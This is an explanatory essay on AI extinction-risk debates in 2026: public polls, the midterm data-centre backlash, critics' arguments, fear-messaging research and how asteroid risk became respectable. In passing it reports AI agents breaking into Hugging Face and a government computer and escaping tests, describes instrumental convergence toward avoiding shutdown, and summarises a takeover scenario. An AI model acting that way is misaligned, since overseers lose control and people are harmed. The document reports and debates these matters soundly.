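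Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill almost everyone, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voters who feel this helpless have little reason to choose a candidate because of their position on AI. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, and in December 2025, two-thirds had little or no confidence that the government would make progress on the country's important problems.

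People in some other countries may feel less helpless than Americans. Axios cited a KPMG study from early 2023 in which 49% of Americans and 45% of Britons were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 86% of people in China. If these answers are honest, people in China could be as concerned as Americans but more hopeful that officials would act. So American polls are a poor guide to how much the subject matters to people in other countries.

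Using AI every day may also make it seem less menacing. *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (BetaNews, 2025) describes a Gallup survey in which 71% of daily users of generative AI saw it as just another technology that people would learn to use, compared with 35% of those who never used it. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so the difference doesn't prove that use reassures anyone. Young adults use AI the most but are also more concerned about it than older people. In the Fox News poll, both use and worry had gone up.

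Slowing AI down would also have drawbacks, and a worried voter may decide that they are too great. The 31% who told Public First that development should continue wanted its benefits, and some of them may also have seen a risk of extinction. The public seems less worried than Trump about losing the lead to China, since slightly fewer than half of Americans told AP-NORC that competing with China on AI was highly important.

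Another explanation is that many people don't hold the belief very firmly. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that people often answer pollsters on subjects they have hardly thought about, and may answer differently the next time. The 17% who told Public First it was "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity correspond to more than 40 million American adults. If that many people truly believed this, they would probably form the largest protest movement in the country's history.

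### Democrats and Republicans

In 2023 Republicans were, if anything, more worried than Democrats. The Reuters/Ipsos poll that May found more concern among Trump's voters than among Biden's, and the AI Policy Institute's poll in July found the parties about level. In September 2026, however, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 told Public First that the risk was at least moderate, compared with 60% of Trump's voters. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group chose the most extreme answer, "almost certain".

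The partisan gap may have widened that autumn. In the Politico poll, 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters saw a significant risk or thought it almost certain, a 9-point gap. In the ABC poll a few weeks later, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk, a 16-point gap. Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and Republicans who take their cues from him would naturally become less worried. But the two polls used different wording, and Politico sorted people by their 2024 vote rather than by party, so some of the apparent widening may come from the method.

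Supporters of the two parties also disagree about how much AI matters. In Pew's survey, 54% of people supporting Democratic candidates for Congress called it very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those supporting Republicans. This 20-point gap is modest next to the 51-point gap on environment and climate policy. In July, 51% of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

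### The elections of 3 November 2026

AI mattered in the midterms, mainly because of data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run it. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff had expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

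Democrats won control of Congress, and several of them had campaigned hard against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted in a race where Husted's support for data centre tax breaks was a major issue. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development" before announcing a halt to new permits. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, including an outright ban in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

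It is less clear that data centres changed many votes. The researchers who wrote that article surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found that opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. Opposition was still linked to voting Democratic after they allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But people may also adopt a position because their favourite candidate holds it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) noted that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their area, yet predominantly voted Republican.

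Republicans also had bigger problems. In exit polls reported by CBS News (2026), Trump's approval rating was 38%, and about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor. When voters chose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

There is no comparable evidence that fear of extinction decided any race. In the August survey, opponents of data centres gave their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), a broad distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and higher utility bills (10%). People who feared extinction would mostly be in the 13%, along with people who distrusted AI for other reasons. One respondent in that group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what Amodei and Sanders had been arguing about.

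People may vote against a data centre because they fear superintelligence or because they fear for the local water supply, and the result doesn't show how many had each reason. If the company found another source of water or built in the next state, the voters worried about water would be satisfied, but those who fear superintelligence would be no safer.

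## Who still dismisses the subject, and does talking about it do harm?

Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but President Donald Trump says he isn't worried about it. Two days after Coxon resigned in September 2026, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He said he was worried about losing to China. In another answer that week, he said people would always have something to stop the machines: "We'll have a little gear. Boom" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *‘It’s going to be fine’*).

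### From fools to liars

On 14 September Trump called the danger a hoax, putting it in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). His AI adviser, David Sacks, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a usually insulting term for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the reaction to Coxon's posts was a "psyop", a coordinated attempt to manipulate the public in election season. A week later Trump was still complaining about "the same people that said, 'We'll all be dead'", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

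Calling the danger a hoax dismisses it with a label that no new fact could count against. If another AI agent broke into a government computer, someone who believes the danger is a hoax could call the break-in part of it. Trump also argued that slowing down would help China, but that is a reason to accept the danger and doesn't show that there is none.

Critics now often accuse people who worry about AI extinction of lying or of being somebody's agents, whereas before 2023 they mostly dismissed them as foolish and too influenced by films. In a May 2026 essay linked in the show notes to Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Wright, an author and journalist, accuses a pro-AI lobby of smearing Sanders, Tegmark and Krueger as stooges of China. In October, Mowshowitz claimed in *AI #189* that opponents were mainly attacking anyone connected with AI safety, above all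 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Mowshowitz is on the side under attack, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of that side, noticed something similar. Marcus thinks the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he objected that people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

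Such attacks may now hurt Republicans more than anyone else. An unnamed industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was one of Trump's most concerned advisers. Cabinet members seldom contradict a president in public, so Bessent's silence doesn't show that he fears ridicule. Some conservatives did object. A PJ Media column, *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), said that calling the warnings a manufactured hoax was "not helpful".

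The older kind of ridicule survives in commentary. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and pictures him "huffing the fumes". The entrepreneur Stephen Messer told Fortune's readers that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous" because the danger makes them important. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, also points out that the predicted mass unemployment hasn't appeared in the statistics. He thinks the people who predicted it switched to extinction in late 2023 because the story about jobs had stopped persuading people. His point about jobs is fair, but his history is wrong, since Hawking gave his warning in 2014 and the extinction statement came out in May 2023.

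Some people still laugh at the subject. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the blogger Alex Wennerberg describes a book talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry. The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction have so little to do with people who protest against data centres. He concludes that very few ordinary people take the doomers very seriously, but the polls contradict him, and people who go to hear Marx are hardly typical.

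When Trump telephoned a technology summit to call the danger a hoax, the audience also laughed, but at a joke about Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who couldn't work the speaker on his phone (International Business Times, *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*). Huang was polite about Coxon and made a criticism that someone can answer. He said that whistleblowing was fine but that the prediction was "not grounded in science" (Business Standard, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*).

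### Does fear sell AI?

Many critics who give reasons begin with money. Nicolas Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), he recalls that cigarette executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives do the reverse, talking about an enormous future danger so that present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the companies seem able to control what they have made. Tegmark had also compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, but he accused them of drawing attention away from extinction.

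Kayser-Bril's best evidence is a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law. He adds that official lists of AI risks did not include the collapse of society before 2023, which is roughly right. Barack Obama's White House did discuss superintelligence in a 2016 report, but concluded that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy.

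The science writer Philip Ball complains in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best. He argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else understands, so reporters repeat Hubinger's 10% without asking where it came from. The Japanese essayist yomoyomo, in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること* (2026), is suspicious of Amodei's call for a slowdown. He or she wonders whether Amodei wants regulation that keeps newcomers out, and whether his rivals agreed so quickly because a joint slowdown would work like a cartel.

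The usual reply to the claim that extinction warnings are a sales campaign is that companies running one would encourage their employees to join in. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, writes that they discourage it, mainly through cultural pressure. In interviews about extinction risk by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, most of the speakers were former employees. This is good evidence against a sales campaign, although a company could also let its chief executive give carefully worded warnings while keeping everyone else quiet. Some of the industry's money has also gone to opponents of strict AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to one such political fund, Leading the Future, though he has since backed out of giving another $25 million.

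The suspicions on the left and the right also contradict each other. Marx has written that apocalyptic stories hype the companies' products, while Trump says that people spread them to sabotage the industry.

But fear of extinction can benefit the companies even if everyone who expresses it is sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the shops closed so that they could sell more. Marcus likewise believes that staff at AI companies really do fear extinction, but that a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful, because each new warning brings in more investment.

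Altman confirmed part of this in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning against superintelligence, had got many people interested in building general AI and had helped DeepMind find funding. But few investors had heard of the idea when DeepMind was looking for money, and by 2026 they could look at AI companies' sales. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI might pose an existential risk, and on 19 November its shares began trading 17% above their offer price, though buyers may have ignored the warning. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) points out that investors have little reason to worry about extinction, because they would not survive to regret the purchase.

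Whether regulation favours large companies depends on what it requires. An expensive licence for every developer would keep small developers out. California's 2025 law on advanced AI instead puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Amodei's proposal that companies agree to limit the rate of progress deserves more of yomoyomo's suspicion, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back.

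### Numbers without a method

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that the probabilities people like Hubinger quote are personal judgements, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from thousands of earlier crashes, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and the number of small impacts, but no similar theory exists for technology and politics.

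Estimates of the risk differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with excellent records at forecasting world events tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. An expert at the 75th percentile of their group gave 12%, at least a hundred times the estimate of a forecaster at the 25th percentile of theirs.

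A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. But the two give the same answers on ordinary questions, and rare events happen too seldom to affect their scores much. If they forecast different sets of events, each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before we could be fairly sure of telling them apart with the Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts. Even if they answered the same questions, it would take tens of thousands.

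Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should not use these numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, such as stopping companies from releasing their models openly. They argue that a government owes the people it restricts an explanation that those people could accept, which a guess does not provide.

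However, if the probability can't be estimated, nobody can call it tiny. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", which is also an estimate. A government that does nothing relies on a guess as much as one that acts. Even the lower of the two medians, 0.38%, is about one chance in 260. Multiplied by eight billion people, that gives an expected toll of about 30 million deaths, not counting future generations.

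Richards and colleagues compare such sums to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss makes any probability above zero seem decisive, so the wager can justify almost anything. But a one in 260 chance of losing eight billion lives is neither a minute probability nor an infinite loss. The numbers are unreliable, but that is a better argument against drastic measures, such as banning a technology, than against modest ones. Letting outside inspectors into an AI company would be worthwhile whether the chance of extinction was 10% or 0.1%.

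### Pinker and the duel

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the usual story of AI extinction rests on confused ideas. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with wanting power. Humans evolved to have both, but engineers needn't build machines that do. He also accuses these people of treating intelligence as a single scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Even a very intelligent machine can't be sure a new drug works until somebody has taken it. A plan to kill everyone would presumably need trials too, and people might notice them.

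The blogger Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends, in one version, with human extinction. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he replies that he needs no special theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if progress continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. Those who fear that a superintelligence would seek power usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal would achieve more of it if it had more resources and nobody switched it off. It might therefore try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, even if it didn't value power for its own sake. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to.

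A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that such a machine would kill everyone. Marcus says he has never seen anyone from that side explain convincingly how it would. Richards and colleagues point out that people supply AI with its electricity, chips and repairs, so a machine that killed them would destroy itself. They accept that this protection would end if the whole economy ran without human workers, but they think this is far off and that people could intervene at each step. In *AI 2027*, people don't intervene because the machine seems trustworthy. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and fills the prairies with factories before it releases biological weapons in mid-2030. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether people would see the danger in time.

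Both men have been rude. Alexander called Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable, and wrote that he had proposed a public debate only because California law forbade him to challenge Pinker to a duel. Pinker took the title of Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, from a comic song about nuclear war. Yet his essay takes 52 minutes to read, and in 2015 a psychologist as well known as Pinker would probably not have written at that length about an idea he considered silly.

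### Does it push out nearer harms?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the extinction statement on the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that AI might one day wipe out humanity but denied that preventing this should be a global priority. They argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signers believed the danger was some way off, harms that had already begun should come first. They also argued that people who misuse AI would do great damage long before AI did any on its own, and that a society that can't deal with present harms is unlikely to manage future ones.

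Richards and colleagues explain how concern about one risk could reduce concern about another. A parliament can pass only so many laws a year, research money is limited, and people pay attention to whatever others are paying attention to. The remedies can also conflict. Banning companies from openly releasing powerful models might keep a dangerous model out of circulation, but it would also make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

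Critics repeated the complaint in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, named data centres and AI weapons as the neglected subjects. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thought the press was missing a deadlier problem, that American regulators no longer function. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on bias, is quoted by yomoyomo making a comparison with a bridge collapse, after which people ask who built the bridge so badly and whether anyone inspected it, not why it decided to fall.

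Hoes and Gilardi, whose experiments found that headlines about catastrophe make people more concerned about it, also tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Participants in the United States and Britain saw headlines about catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, or saw no headlines, and then said how much various dangers from AI concerned them. Those who had read about catastrophe were just as concerned about present harms as the others were. In every group, people were much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

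This is strong evidence about what people feel just after reading the news, because Hoes and Gilardi used large samples and registered their plans in advance. But the participants could worry about every risk at once, while Richards and colleagues were talking about institutions, which have limited time and money and have to choose. An editor can run only one lead story, and a committee that spends the morning on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition.

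The limited evidence from newspapers mostly goes against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out nearer dangers. In the counts of international news and Swedish opinion pieces, nearer dangers got far more space than extinction, and in Sweden the gap widened after ChatGPT came out. These counts can't show how much more editors would have printed about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction. But data centres were still an election issue eight weeks after the panic of September 2026.

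There is less evidence about budgets. In 2023 Erich Grunewald, a researcher who himself worries about extinction, looked at search traffic, donations and online followings for people who campaign on AI's present harms. He found no sign that they lost attention or donations when extinction became news. His figures cover only a few months, and interest in AI was growing overall that year, which could have hidden a loss.

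California's legislature has managed to do both. In autumn 2025 the governor signed two laws within two weeks, the one on advanced AI and another, prompted by harm to teenagers, on companion chatbots. Britain is a better example for the critics. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its work so that it could concentrate on more serious dangers. Ministers were thinking more about national security threats, such as cyberattacks and weapons, than about extinction, but the change still shows that a public body may drop one AI risk to make room for another.

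### Does alarm backfire?

Frightening people could also make them stop listening. The communication researcher Kim Witte published the most influential theory of this in 1992. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If they see little threat, they ignore the warning. If they see a serious one, they consider whether they could do anything that would work. If they think they could, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise they try to deal with their fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or getting angry with whoever raised it.

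Suppose a leaflet about house fires comes with a free smoke alarm. A frightened reader can install the alarm. If the leaflet describes only the fires, she can only worry, and she may decide that the fire brigade is exaggerating.

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, most of them from studies about health, with more than 27,000 people in total. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so about 61% of those who saw one would score above the median person in the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 (67%) when the message also told people they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 (58%) when it didn't. They found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired overall.

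Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues are less reassured. In 2013 they included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to act, and that measured what people did, not just what they intended to do. Only six qualified, and in these a greater threat changed behaviour only when people could do something effective about it.

Extinction by AI looks like a hard case on Witte's model, because the threat could hardly be worse and most people can do very little about it. The Business Times describes a reader who is exasperated by each new warning and asks what he is supposed to do about it. Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, felt much the same. Warnings about smoking or seat belts tell people to do something simple that protects them personally, whereas writing to a senator about superintelligence protects a voter only if a great many others do the same and several governments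 agree.

Research on climate change is a closer comparison, because there too one person's effort makes almost no difference. In a 2011 study, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students at Berkeley an article on global warming that ended either in disaster or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after reading the disastrous ending. This is a backfire effect, but the sample was very small. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of communicating about the climate on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased sharing of information on social media the most, by about 12%. But none of the 11 got people to work harder at a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. If AI is similar, blunt warnings will spread widely, as Coxon's did,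 without producing many activists.

A warning that gives a date carries a further risk, since the date may pass without a disaster. *AI 2027* named the year its writers thought most likely, and Pinker pointed out in late November 2026 that it was about six weeks away. He makes the forecast sound more foolish than it was. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027, and the killing happens in 2030. The writers also said it might well take longer. But few people will remember those details if 2028 arrives and life is normal. Geoffrey Hinton has already had this problem, as critics still bring up his 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or ten years.

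Giving a probability does little to protect a forecaster's reputation. In November, Wennerberg reports, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that problems with AI would make normal life impossible within a year. Even if that estimate is exactly right, there is an 80% chance that he will look like a crank in November 2027. People who predict extinction can never get credit for being right, so over the years the public sees only the failed predictions.

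False alarms may weaken later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An obvious precaution for people who warn about AI is to predict smaller events that can be checked sooner. For example, people who had said that AI agents might escape from tests gained credibility in July 2026 without any deaths.

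### Whether to say "extinction"

Even people who agree about the danger disagree about how to describe it. Some think it wiser to talk to politicians about job losses, deepfakes or terrorists with AI-designed viruses. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons, which Yudkowsky shares, for talking about superintelligence openly:

1. People notice when someone argues for a cause he considers secondary, and they stop trusting him.
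2. Plain speech works. At a dinner where others had brought up terrorists, an elected official told Soares that his own fear was of an AI that improved itself and wiped everyone out, perhaps within three years.
3. Laws against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism won't stop companies from building superintelligence.
4. There may be no time to lead people gently from familiar dangers to this one.

Some events of 2026 support the second reason. Mowshowitz writes that Casar, who introduced the pause bill with Sanders, became convinced of the danger by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but after Coxon resigned, at least six members of Congress dropped in on one of his meetings to ask what to do and how much time was left. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in about a week as in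 the year before. No earlier warning about jobs or deepfakes seems to have had that effect. Even so, AI ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues in his polling, about level with crime, and the break-ins that summer had already made people more receptive.

Soares's evidence is weaker than it sounds, because officials who agree to have dinner with him are probably already interested. He also describes his opponents as hiding their views, which is true of only some of them. Others care about job losses for their own sake, or think extinction is possible but unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 2% would mislead people by opening every conversation with extinction.

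There is a practical case for talking about nearer harms. Hoes and Gilardi found that people worry about them more, and Witte's model suggests that a warning works better when people can do something useful in response. For example, parents can campaign to keep a chatbot away from children and see the result within a year. Milder language also attracts more cautious allies, as it did for *Pacing the Frontier*. A blunt warning is easier to turn into a party cause, as happened within a week of Coxon's posts.

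The milder approach may succeed and still leave the larger danger unaddressed. A legislator who fears AI-designed viruses will support tests for whether a model can design one, but that fear gives her no reason to object when a company that passes the tests lets AI take over its research. A speaker can avoid this by mentioning both dangers and saying which one worries him more, but then he has to talk about extinction after all.

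Wennerberg thinks tone matters more than word choice. Hubinger reported the possible death of everyone as if it were a "fun little factoid", and Shlegeris buried it in careful qualifications. Wennerberg writes that if he thought there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year, he would be out of his mind. He finds the protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates easier to believe, because they behave as though they mean it.

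Calm isn't good evidence of insincerity, since surgeons talk calmly about death and most people stayed calm through the Cold War. But surgeons don't usually cause the diseases they treat, whereas Hubinger says that AI may kill everyone and works at Anthropic, a company that builds it. He may believe that Anthropic makes that outcome less likely than a more careless company would, but a listener who doesn't know that argument may well see a contradiction and decide that he can't be serious.

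## When has a danger that was laughed at become respectable?

Astronomers who warned about asteroids in the early 1990s also had trouble being taken seriously. They called the problem the giggle factor, which the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* explained in 2000 as people's tendency to snicker at such warnings as if they came from Chicken Little. NASA now spends roughly $300 million a year on protecting the Earth from asteroids, and hardly anyone mocks the work. Tegmark's comparison of AI to an asteroid raises the question of how asteroid risk became respectable and whether AI risk could do so in the same way.

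Two dangers from technology became less respectable over time. Most scientists came to dismiss the fear of self-replicating nanomachines, and the year-2000 computer bug went from a serious worry to a joke.

### Why people laughed at asteroids

Asteroid impacts are hard to take seriously because large ones are so rare that none has killed anyone in recorded history, whereas floods kill people every year. *Impact lethality and risks* puts the chance of an impact large enough to threaten civilisation at about one in several hundred thousand per year, and the toll at perhaps a quarter of humanity. At one in 500,000, with six billion people alive, that averages 3,000 deaths a year, which is comparable to floods or earthquakes.

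Some scientists saw the danger of asteroid impacts early. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman 1998), by an astronomer who took part in many of the events, mentions a Harvard colleague who wrote about it in 1941 and an MIT engineering class that planned a defence in the late 1960s, but neither led anywhere. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues published evidence in *Science* that an asteroid about six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. They had found a thin layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, in rock from the time of the extinction.

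A year later, NASA held a workshop on whether the same thing could happen to humans. Its report never came out. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the workshop's chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report, though some people suspected NASA of suppressing it because it discussed using nuclear weapons in space. Silence about a danger isn't always due to fear or ridicule.

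Other scientists were wary of the subject too. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on the present danger from impacts, partly because they thought it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs. After an appeal, they accepted it as a poster. Science later rejected a longer article without sending it out for review, and Nature published it in 1994.

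Congress was more receptive. In 1990 a House committee told NASA to study how to find and stop dangerous asteroids. The first study, the Spaceguard Survey report of 1992, proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. The telescopes would find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide over 25 years.

The second study did the subject a lot of harm. It began with a workshop at Los Alamos, where the United States had developed the atomic bomb. Edward Teller, often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb. Other weapons scientists proposed defences against small asteroids, which burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. The organisers kept reporters out, which made the reporters more suspicious. The Cold War had just ended, and a Wall Street Journal headline read "Never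 mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

So some of the mockery expressed a reasonable suspicion that weapons designers were looking for work. Mellor (2007) later argued in *Colliding Worlds* that the astronomers' own stories of technology saving the world had drawn them towards the weapons designers. But people also laughed at anyone who raised the subject. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech, columnists and humorists made fun of him. NASA printed very few copies of the two reports and issued no press release. It had offered about $1.5 million for research to improve the search, but gave out less than $500,000 in 1993.

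### The comet and the money

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, leaving black spots as large as the Earth that people could see from their gardens with small telescopes. Before the last fragment had hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history by NASA staff members Landis, Johnson and Fast, credits the comet with much of the programme's impetus.

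However, the comet's immediate effect soon wore off. NASA delivered the plan in August 1995 but recommended against starting the survey because of budget pressures, and Congress held no hearings. Interest returned in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028. They withdrew the claim within a day, but a House subcommittee held hearings in May, and two films about impacts came out that summer. NASA set up an office for near-Earth objects that year and committed to finding 90% of the asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

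People were still laughing after the search for asteroids had begun. In March 2003 an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development called the giggle factor "the biggest barrier we have" (Lyman 2003, *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists*). So a government acted before the danger from asteroids had become fully respectable, and having a NASA office probably helped to make it respectable.

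In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids over 140 metres wide by 2020, but didn't specify any money for it. The table shows how spending and discoveries grew. It combines Chapman's estimates for 1998 and the count from *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (2004) with figures from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) and the ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026).

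| Year | NASA's annual budget for the problem | Near-Earth asteroids known |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | About $1.4–1.8 million | Fewer than 500 |
| 2004 | About $4 million | Over 2,500 |
| 2014 | $40 million | About 11,200 |
| 2026 | $304 million (requested) | About 40,500 |

In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, Dreier (2019) attributes most of the tenfold increase between 2004 and 2014 to a change in plans for astronauts. In 2010 Barack Obama's government cancelled a return to the Moon and decided to send people to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find a suitable one. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history, gives the same explanation. A meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in February 2013, blowing out windows and injuring more than a thousand people, but Dreier points out that the White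 House had already settled on $40 million for 2014 by then.

In 2016 NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office. Congress then began funding DART, a spacecraft designed to knock an asteroid off course, before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier suspects that this had a lot to do with a laboratory in Maryland that was running out of planetary missions to build. In September 2022 DART hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened each orbit by about half an hour.

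Both famous events therefore came after officials had begun to act. Congress asked for studies four years before the comet hit Jupiter, and the White House proposed its first large budget increase three years before Chelyabinsk. The events strengthened the case for programmes that already existed. Much of the money came for reasons that had little to do with fear of asteroids, but the astronomers had a search ready that it could fund.

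Asteroid risk is now a respectable subject, but the problem isn't solved. By late 2024, astronomers had found only about 44% of the asteroids over 140 metres wide, according to the House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025). In February 2026, space officials said there was still no way to deflect undiscovered asteroids, even though the DART deflection test had worked (The Washington Times, 2026).

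### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines far smaller than a living cell that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules one at a time. He calculated that if each assembler copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of material first. The fear was that some would escape and turn every living thing into more assemblers. Drexler wrote that people who knew the subject called this the "gray goo problem".

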